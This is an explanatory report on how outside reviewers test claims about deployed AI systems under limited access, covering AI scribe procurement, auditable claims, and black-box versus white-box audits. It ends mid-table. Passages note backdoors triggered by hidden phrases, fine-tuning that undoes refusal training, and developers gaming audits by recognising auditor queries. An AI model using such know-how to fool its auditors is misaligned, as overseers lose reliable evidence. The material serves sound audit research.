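# Testing claims about a deployed AI system that reviewers can only partly inspect

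## The question, the parties and the limits on inspection

In a review of an AI system, someone outside the team that built or runs it checks whether statements about the system are true. The statements may concern its outputs (how often a transcript contains a wrong word) or its management (who must approve a payment before the system makes it). The review informs a stakeholder, a person or body with a decision to make, such as a hospital that may buy the product, a regulator that may permit it, or a patient whose records it will help to write. The developer builds the model or product and the operator runs it for users, though one firm may do both. The reviewer usually sees only part of what these firms hold. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

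Ontario faced this problem when it bought AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the medical note. The trust question is what a stakeholder wants to know before relying on a system. In this case, it is whether a clinician may put such a note in a patient's file. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, drew up its list of approved vendors. Vendors first attested that their products met a set of requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. All 20 approved vendors had errors in their notes. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, nine fabricated material such as a referral that nobody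 had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy counted for 4% of the marks and had no pass mark, so a vendor could score zero on it and still qualify.

The vendors' claims were therefore a poor guide, at least on comprehensive notes. This could have happened without anyone lying. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the trade in AI systems to George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When sellers describe good and bad products in the same marketing language, buyers discount a careful firm's claims as much as a careless one's.

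Supply Ontario's test was better evidence but still limited, because two recordings can show that a system makes mistakes but are far too few to show how often. A system that erred in one consultation out of ten would make no mistakes in two randomly chosen consultations 81% of the time. Participants in a discussion published by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also pointed out that these tools change quickly and that the results describe those in use through summer 2025.

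At the other extreme, the province could have asked to examine everything: the models, the training data, the code and the logs of real consultations, 20 times over. Few buyers could obtain or afford that, and the United States government does not ask even its own agencies to try. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, requires them to check that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) instructs agencies to get "sufficient information" from vendors but, where practicable, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. The minimum is an acceptable-use policy, a summary card on the model, system or data, user guides and a channel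 for complaints. The vendor or developer writes nearly all of that material, and Hickok (2026) criticised the policy for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

### Trust, trustworthiness and enough evidence

Everyday trust is partly a feeling, which a reviewer cannot test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower sense of the word. It starts from the sociologist Diego Gambetta's account, in which we trust people when we judge them likely enough to act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, that cooperating with them is worth considering. Claims and evidence change that judgement. In the paper, a developer "earns" trust when someone supplies evidence to substantiate claims about the developer's behaviour. Trust in this sense is the confidence that one party gains in another's claims through evidence, and it is well calibrated when it is proportional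 to that evidence.

They acknowledge that this narrowing has drawbacks. It leaves out other things that matter, such as the developer's values, whether it consults the people its product affects, and whether those people have any recourse when things go wrong. Some important claims cannot be verified at all. A vendor might also prove every claim it makes without making any about what the stakeholder cares about. Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise a version of this concern. They want evidence of what happens to people once a system is in use, and consider a record of careful internal process insufficient.

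Whether a system is trustworthy is a separate question from whether anyone trusts it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does well what its makers intend, dependably avoids undesirable behavior, and will dependably be used correctly by the people who work with it. The last condition is easy to forget. Tate cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without raising detection rates in ordinary clinical practice. Similarly, a doctor who would catch an AI scribe's errors when rested may miss them at the end of a long clinic.

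Interviews with staff can show how far they trust a system, but not whether that trust is justified. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils and found that they differed widely over how accurate their transcription tools were. Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the system. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators, though the public might well have taken it into account.

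A system may be sound even though nobody outside the developer, including the stakeholder who must decide whether to use it, has grounds to think so. Tate recalls that early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would bear. He calls a system "assured" only if the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts, though staff can be fond of a system that is not trustworthy.

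On this account, whether a product is trustworthy depends on whose trust the decision needs, how much confidence it requires, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies. All three can vary while the product stays the same, so the question can't be answered without knowing who is asking and what they plan to do. A vendor wants to know that the product will be profitable and its liability bearable, while a regulator wants to know that it meets the law. Tate suggests that a body protecting public safety might tolerate less risk of injury than a manufacturer or an insurer would. The confidence required also depends on the use. Evidence that would justify a trial in which the doctor checks each note against her own memory of the visit might be far too weak to justify signing notes without reading them.

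### From question to finding

A review has five stages. It starts with the trust question, which the reviewer turns into one or more claims, statements that could be true or false, such as "a clinician approves every note before it enters the file". The reviewer then examines the evidence that bears on each claim, makes a finding on each, and answers the original question only as far as the findings allow.

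Reviewers can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, define these findings for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages. In their example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. Suppose the firm has tied this claim to a written policy and a single month. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one email within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every email within that scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing record.

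The definitions are asymmetric because a claim about every email is easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated exception contradicts it, even if half the logs are missing, but a thousand compliant emails do not support it if another might have been sent without being recorded. Contradicting a claim can also require complete records. If the alleged breach is that nobody approved an email, the reviewer must know that the file of approvals has no gaps, because a lost approval looks the same as one that was never given. Who keeps the records also matters. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing was left out.

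A claim is undecidable when the evidence obtained is consistent with the claim being either true or false. This result does not count against the claim, even weakly, but a buyer who treats it as a pass is again taking the vendor's word. The same three values apply to claims about error rates, except that a numerical threshold replaces the single exception. For example, two notes from a scribe, neither naming a wrong drug, would not be enough to decide whether fewer than one note in a hundred does.

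### Audit, evaluation and assurance

The terms for this work overlap badly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. They use verification more narrowly, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. An audit provides assurance, and the level of assurance is the confidence one can reasonably place in its conclusions.

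*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as one large part of assurance. It uses "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to establish what is wrong. It uses "assurance" for work that also examines the processes behind those outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims at improvement. The paper notes that other researchers use "audit" for much of what it calls assurance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. But it also describes internal audits by a company's own staff, which outsiders tend not to regard as credible or independent.

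This disagreement is mostly about labels, and a stakeholder can avoid it by asking what a given piece of work produced. An evaluation produces a measurement, such as an error rate. An audit compares records, practices or claims with a criterion set beforehand. Assurance is the confidence that the work justifies in the stakeholder, and professional auditors grade it by strength.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a United States government agency, distinguishes evaluations that check whether a system performs as its maker claims from evaluations that apply criteria independent of those claims. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) says an advantage of the first kind is that it lends itself to yes-or-no findings. But a reviewer who tests only the vendor's claims lets the vendor decide what gets tested. Reviewers can keep the clear findings and still choose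 the subject by starting from the stakeholder's question and deriving the claims to test from it.

### Why reviewers see only a part

Commercial secrecy accounts for much of the restriction. Ontario also bought a service that verifies people's identity by facial recognition, and the Auditor General of Ontario found that this proprietary product did not show clearly how it reached its decisions. One of the two test reports supplied by the vendor described its own sample of 214 people as "too small", and the ministry did not challenge it. NTIA notes that secrecy also makes tests harder to repeat. Firms have a less respectable motive for withholding information too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors information they can use against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk.

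Other restrictions protect people outside the firm. The best evidence about a medical scribe would be recordings of real consultations alongside the notes it made of them, but these contain patients' voices, diagnoses and medical histories. Developers also have a security reason to withhold details of how their safeguards work, since those details can help someone break them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that developers already hold back some details of how their systems might assist with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

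Cost limits inspection even when all the parties are willing. An auditor who takes less on trust has to check more things directly, so an audit costs more when more confidence is required.

A public office often buys from a reseller, or gets a language model inside a larger software product, and its supplier may know little about the model. OMB tells agencies that what they can learn in such cases depends on whether the original developer will cooperate through the intermediary. Training data may come from another firm. Verma and colleagues describe poor labelling and limited documentation in datasets from outside vendors.

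The last obstacle would remain even if reviewers could inspect everything. A large model's behaviour comes from a vast number of learned weights, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why the model wrote the wrong drug name. Developers have this difficulty too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say that internal evaluation falls short partly because developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of what they build.

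Some of these obstacles are easier to overcome than others. Firms routinely show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, such as letting part of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Secrecy, privacy and security are therefore often reasons to limit who can inspect a system, and reviewers have reason to question a vendor who cites them to refuse all inspection. A bigger budget helps with cost, but only better science can make opaque systems easier to understand, and that progress is slow. No agreement can supply records that nobody kept. Verma and colleagues count missing logs and incomplete documentation among the main barriers to auditing AI, and attribute them partly to developers who regard such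 paperwork as optional.

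## Turning a public statement into a claim that can be tested

Before asking for any records, a reviewer has to work out what the firm has claimed. The claims appear in advertisements, contracts, internal policies and the documents that developers publish about their models, and new laws will add more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) explains that these developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, which can be a system card summarising the model's risks, safeguards and test results. They send their summaries of catastrophic risk assessments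 to the regulator in confidence, so most outside reviewers will have only the public documents.

### Finding the claims in a statement

A single sentence of marketing can contain several claims. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the United States consumer protection agency, the company claimed that the tool was over 98 percent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. This combines an accuracy rate with two statements of scope, one about the kinds of text and one about the programs that wrote it. Any of these could be false while the others are true. The FTC says Workado also claimed to have built the tool from varied sources, including blogs and Wikipedia, so that average users would get more accurate results. A reviewer could check the company's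 records to see which sources it used, but would have to compare versions of the tool to find out whether those sources improved accuracy for average users.

Customers also infer claims that the company never wrote. A teacher who read the advertisement would probably assume that the tool seldom flags an essay that a student wrote unaided, but the accuracy figure does not guarantee this. On a test set of 980 AI-written texts and 20 human ones, a program that labelled everything as AI-written would score 98% while mislabelling all 20 human texts. The reviewer should therefore write the implied claim down separately, as a rate of false accusations. Advertising law in the United States already holds sellers to what they imply as well as what they state. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* describes the FTC's proposal to apply its long-standing deception test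 to AI products, though the statement would not itself create new legal obligations.

The National Law Review quotes the FTC's finding that independent testing put the accuracy of Workado's detector on general-purpose content at 53%. Workado had claimed 98% accuracy and said the detector covered all types of text, so it could not reply that the 98% described some other kind of writing. The final order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

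Some words in a public statement must be tied to something measurable before they can be tested. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), separates criteria, which people can measure directly, from constructs, which they cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. The brief recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In Ontario's purchase of AI scribes, "comprehensive notes" was a construct. A reviewer could count the notes that omit a drug or a diagnosis, but would still have to argue that these omissions are what a clinician would mean by an incomplete note.

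The reviewer then sorts the claims, because different kinds need different evidence. A governance claim, such as "a clinician approves every note", concerns how people and procedures manage the system, and records of what they did can settle it. An output reliability claim, such as "fewer than one note in a hundred names a wrong drug", concerns how often the outputs are right, or wrong in a stated way, and the reviewer tests it by comparing a sample of outputs with correct answers. A vendor that advertises "accurate, clinician-approved notes" has made both kinds of claim, and evidence that clinicians approve the notes does not establish that the notes are accurate. Workado's statement about its training material is a governance claim because it describes what the developer did, even though it appeared in an advertisement about accuracy.

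### The four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an AI agent auditable when its author has specified four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period covered;
3. the required records, which the reviewer must be able to obtain from named writers;
4. the decision rule.

The reviewer compares the system's actions with the policy, and needs the version number because firms revise their policies. Much published documentation lacks such a policy. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that model cards, data cards and system cards describe how developers trained and tested a system, but none of them sets out the binding rules for its behaviour in use. The reviewer uses the actions and period to work out how many cases to look for. Naming the writers matters because a record's reliability depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

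The reviewer and the operator should agree on the decision rule before anyone opens the records. Otherwise the operator could look at an awkward email and decide that the claim never covered it. The reviewer could also cheat, by tightening the standard after seeing the results.

The definition adapts a practice from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Under that standard, a practitioner considering an engagement asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao and colleagues borrow this structure but leave aside sampling, auditor independence and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), so their findings are not assurance opinions in the professional sense.

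"Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition because it specifies no policy, period, records or rule. Even a complete log of the agent's actions could not contradict it, because nobody has said which events would count as unsafe. This problem differs from an undecidable finding, which can occur even when a claim is well specified. For example, a storage fault might destroy a log, and the remedy would be better record-keeping. To fix "our agent is safe", the firm has to say what it means, probably by making several claims, such as that the agent never deletes a client's files and never sends them outside the firm. Even if the reviewer found support for all of these claims, the agent might still pose dangers that nobody had listed.

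Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, with the earliest of these duties applying from December 2027. But as Zhao and colleagues note, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. They suggest that buyers ask vendors during procurement to state their claims in the four-part form and confirm that the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can get the records.

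### Rewriting the email claim

The firm mentioned in the previous section, whose agent emails documents to outsiders, states that "a person approves every external email". This statement does not specify a policy, period, record or writer. Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

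P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by a separate system called an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and identify the exact file, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Permissions that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's delivery log, and the three-way decision rule from the previous section applies.

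The new version is much easier to test, but it covers less. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential paragraph into a message without affecting the test result. It also leaves out April and any email sent under another version of the policy. A person may approve several documents for one recipient at once, but most readers of the original sentence would picture someone looking at each email. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval, arguing that asking for a click on every action may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without scrutiny. That is a reasonable argument, but the firm's customers should still know that "approves" includes batch approval.

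The rewritten claim is stricter than the original in one respect. Someone who clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window has approved the email in the everyday sense, but that click is not a grant under P-7. The rewritten claim could therefore be false even if the firm's sentence was true. A finding that the rewritten claim is true or false doesn't automatically apply to the original.

No version of the claim covers what the approver understood or intended, or who is legally responsible. The worksheet that Zhao and colleagues fill in for this example has the firm's original words in its top row and these limits in its last, so a reader can compare what the firm said with what the reviewer tested. The example is hypothetical, and nobody ran an agent to produce it. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, but they propose doing so by planting known violations in complete records, deleting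 some of the records and scoring the resulting findings.

### Six common claims

Zhao and colleagues apply the same treatment to six claims that operators often make. The table condenses theirs.

| Claim as stated | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records whose identifiers match the versions of the model, tools and controls in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
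| "Every external action is logged." | Entries that match, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
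| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and a checkpoint that another party can verify, plus a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The version evaluated, a comparison with a trivial baseline for each data source, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds for a new deployment or data source |

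All but the last are governance claims. Current guidance has a gap that affects the documentation claim. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers documentation of models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work. A firm could therefore follow the draft exactly without describing the approval step its customers rely on.

Both claims about logs need a second record because a log cannot show what its writer left out. The word "tamper-proof" is also a problem, because cryptographic signatures and checkpoints can't show that changing a log is impossible. They can expose later changes, which makes the log tamper-evident.

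How to test the policy claim depends largely on what the policy contains. Software can check whether an email had a valid grant, but it is much harder for software to check whether the email disclosed identifying information, since a job title and a village name may be enough to identify a patient. Someone would have to read the emails and judge, so that part of the claim is better treated as an output reliability claim, with a sample of emails and an error rate.

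The last claim is about over-privilege, which means giving an agent more permissions than its task needs. Zhao and colleagues use their own benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to show how little a headline score can mean. A set of five detection rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The detection rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. A vendor could accurately report the 0.654 alone, but a buyer would learn very little from it.

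### How published claims measure up

Two studies from 2026 examined how well public documents support the claims in them. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a system behaves as its developers intend) from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark. On a three-point scale based on principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 38.1% of the claims were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%), about 42% were in between, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

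These figures measure how well public documents support a claim. An unsubstantiated claim may be true, and the developer may hold excellent evidence for it in private, but a buyer who has only the model card can't tell. One possible reason safety claims are poorly supported is that safety is a construct, while many evaluation claims are about scores on a named test, but Mahule's figures don't establish this.

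In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury applied a stricter test, asking whether outsiders could validate a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, 21% passed. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and no access to the evaluation's context. A firm could fix the first two by writing more carefully, but to fix the third it would have to release more material or give outsiders access.

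Promises about conduct have similar problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to 16 companies. The average score was 52%. For the commitment to keep model weights secure, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The rubric scored only what companies had publicly disclosed, so a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security and hadn't disclosed it. A reviewer using the three findings described earlier would call many of those cases undecidable. That finding is less harsh than a zero, but it gives people who rely on the commitment no more reassurance.

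### When the test changes the claim

A claim can also change while a reviewer is preparing to test it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited what Lita, a companion chatbot they had built, said about itself. Nine of their colleagues used Lita on Slack for about a month. Its software stored 184 first-person notes about what it had supposedly noticed about itself. Ikeda gave all the notes to a different language model, which drafted seven statements for users to rate. Ikeda then revised the statements.

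Thirty-three of the notes described small changes. The drafting process condensed these into one broad statement, that Lita "feels itself changing and growing through conversations with everyone". No single note in the store made this claim. Only one of the nine users agreed with it, and each could judge only their own conversations. Their answers are evidence about the summary, but they can't settle whether any of the 33 notes was true.

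The software audit involved another substitution, which Ikeda and Ishikawa handled more carefully. Lita's designers had intended it to learn about users by matching new observations with old ones and raising its confidence in those that recurred. They found from the code and logs that this never happened. The matching test split text at spaces, which the Japanese entries did not contain, so it could not find a match. The store of observations about users discarded 73.6% of the 402 it received. Users nevertheless rated "understood my interests" at the midpoint of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that the records contradict the claim that the designed mechanism worked, but leave open whether Lita understood its users in some other way. It might have, because the surviving observations still fed into its replies.

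Other claims had stronger support. The software kept all 253 of the facts it stored about users and retrieved 39 of them more than once, which supports the claim that Lita remembered past conversations. The transcripts also supported a statement that Lita was "sensitive to sound". Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated, compared with 3.5% of the users' messages. But the authors describe this result as a behavioural tendency, because using such words is not the same as being sensitive to sound.

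They argue that users can check what a companion says about itself when the evidence is in its visible behaviour or their own experience, but not when it is in the system's internal workings. A user can notice that the chatbot remembered a birthday, but not that it discarded hundreds of observations. Because the ratings come from nine colleagues and cover one product, they are weak evidence about companions in general. The software fault and the change in the claim about growth do not depend on the sample size.

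*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking AI-produced research, distinguishes an author's claim, the artefact that someone runs (such as a formal proof or a statistical script) and the verdict that the checking tool returns. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but no tool checks whether the artefact matches the claim. If it doesn't, the verdict is still correct, "but about something else". Incentives can widen this gap. For example, if an AI system translates a mathematical argument for proof-checking software and is judged only by whether the software accepts the result, it may keep revising until it has replaced the original argument. A firm that rewrites its own claims for an auditor has a similar incentive.

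### The objection from verifiability

If every public statement has to be rewritten before it can be tested, reviewers may end up testing the claims that are easiest to rewrite. A firm can log who approved an email far more easily than whether that person was paying attention. If the reviewer tests only the approvals, the firm will work on those, and nobody will check whether the approvers are paying attention.

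Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, raise an objection of this kind to cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders verify specific claims without full access to a system. To build such a method, researchers have to translate a messy governance problem into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that these translations rest on shared assumptions that the field has not examined, and that existing methods contain systematic fallacies as a result. Dishonest developers can exploit the loopholes, and the public then trusts a process that does not deserve it. For example, a developer might train its model on the dataset that an auditor uses and then correctly prove that the model is highly accurate on that dataset.

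Their argument has a narrower target, but it seems to extend to the whole practice of testing claims against records. In the email example, an approval from a signed-in account is used as a proxy for a person's considered judgement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds a comparable "specification gap" between the goals of transparency and what training-data rules require companies to disclose.

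Law may be making the problem worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that governments now expect verifiable evidence about deception, hidden objectives and early signs of losing control of a system, though existing assurance methods were not designed to supply it. It counts at least 13 jurisdictions that have adopted or strengthened instruments of this sort. If regulators demand such evidence and firms can produce only test scores, regulators will be tempted to accept the scores instead.

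Supporters of formal verification concede part of this. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching mathematical proofs to an agent's important actions, but acknowledges that each proof covers only the formal rule someone encoded. It leaves governance and risk management to decide whether that rule was the right one.

The usual reply is that reviewers can list what they did not test. Zhao and colleagues do this in the last column of their table. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, would attach assumptions and a limitation to every piece of evidence. For example, a signed and time-stamped approval can show that nobody has altered the record since a certain date, but not that the approver understood the consequences. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting an evaluation's main claims and their justifications.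 *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) goes further, arguing that the stated boundaries of a formal proof make it meaningful as evidence and so are not a weakness.

This reply addresses the worry about misplaced trust fairly well. A buyer who sees "whether approvers read the attachments" on the untested list can look for other evidence, perhaps by watching approvers or slipping in a few requests they ought to refuse. That fits with the mixture of technical and non-technical verification that Paris and colleagues want.

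Listing what was not tested works less well against the worry about priorities. A firm can list the hard questions as untested every year and never address them, and it can still narrow a claim until the claim passes. The list will also omit dangers that its author overlooked, which is a particular concern when the author is the vendor. A reviewer can reduce that risk by building the list from the stakeholder's trust question instead of from the vendor's claims. Suppose a client wants to know whether the email agent could leak its documents, and the rewritten claim covers only attachments sent in March. The list would then have to include text pasted into messages and any other route by which the agent could pass on what it has read.

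## What each kind of access lets a reviewer learn

Whether a reviewer can check those other routes depends on what the firm lets the reviewer see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access to an AI system into four kinds: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box.

### Four kinds of access

A reviewer with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. Supply Ontario tested the AI scribes this way. Black-box access suits claims about outputs, such as how often a note names the wrong drug, because the reviewer can choose the inputs. It can reveal failures but can't rule them out, since nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues point out that standard test sets tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger, such as a backdoor, where a hidden phrase makes a model misbehave.

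Black-box access also doesn't show which part of a product is responsible for its behavior. If an AI scribe never prints a patient's home address, the model may have learned to leave it out, or a separate filter may delete it afterwards. The difference matters because the second protection disappears if someone switches off the filter. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

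Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote. A note looks the same whether an AI scribe chose a drug name with 99% probability or with 51% over a similar-sounding drug. With these probabilities, a reviewer can test a claim that the product flags uncertain words for the clinician. They also help reviewers search for inputs that make the system fail, but they don't show why the model was uncertain.

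White-box access gives a reviewer full access to the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The reviewer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further. Gradients make the search for failures much faster because the reviewer can follow them towards a harmful input instead of guessing. Fine-tuning helps test a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. A model that refuses every harmful request in a black-box test may therefore still have the ability.

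Casper and colleagues also give an example about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which a reviewer checks whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the reviewer can only compare replies to liberal and conservative users. With white-box access, the reviewer can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of similar replies. But the classifier might also fail because it is too weak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

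Even complete white-box access does little to help a reviewer check governance claims, because a model's weights contain no record of who approved an email. The reviewer needs outside-the-box access, which means documents, source code, training data, logs (including the three in the email example), details of how the operator uses the system, and the results of internal tests. A reviewer can also use this material to decide what to test. If the developer's own staff found that a scribe struggles with certain accents, an outside reviewer can start there. Training data can expose problems directly. Casper and colleagues cite reviews of widely used datasets that found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. But documents describe a system without showing how it behaves, and they vary greatly in detail, with a model card revealing far less than complete test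 records.

### The 2024 dispute over black-box audits

As far as was publicly known in 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models relied almost entirely on black-box access, perhaps with a model card. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. They also warned that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

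Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should receive at least black-box access, because seeing only the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture without its weights would not tell them which model resulted. The same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the training settings and the random numbers used to start training, and these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this model multiplicity or underspecification. A reviewer who had only an AI scribe's training recordings could learn that they included few elderly patients, but not how often the finished product misheard such patients.

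Such material is still useful. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts in its news feed. Its own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public didn't learn this until a whistleblower revealed it in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting. But they maintain that only access to the trained model provides evidence about the particular system people will use. Black-box access, the weakest form of such access, is like crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. It reveals few trade secrets, and auditors can run the same test on competing products and try situations that have not yet arisen.

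The two positions are mostly compatible. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context, since it can't reveal what developers intended or whether they follow good practice. They would decide how much more access to grant by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Casper and colleagues don't propose giving up queries, which white-box access includes. The papers don't conflict over documents and data either, since Casper and colleagues want these in addition to model access, while Cen and Alur object to them as a replacement for it.

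Researchers disagree about how much access an audit should normally include. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, partly because nobody can run a custom investigation of every AI product. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever a decision calls for more scrutiny, and believe developers can control the risk of leaks. The right level of access probably depends on the stakes and the claim being tested. A clinic comparing 20 AI scribes could learn most of what it needs to know by testing them on a large shared set of recordings. But if a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, a long series of refusals is poor evidence, and the reviewer needs to fine-tune the model to test the claim.

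Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee assumes that the company answers each query with the deployed model's unaltered response. A company that recognises the auditor's queries could send back something else.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Neither paper measured how much a given amount of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later did so in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied the auditor's access together with the number of queries and the computing power available for analysing the answers.

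Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do the audit. They increased access in steps. The first probe saw only the system's final output. The next also saw the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and later ones saw the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The number of adjustable parameters in the probe represented computing power. They trained a probe for every combination of the three resources, using those resources alone, and scored it on fresh cases whose answers they knew. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

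| Task | Systems audited | What the probe had to decide | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | How far apart the average predictions for two groups are | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the developer returned the model's response to a different input | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
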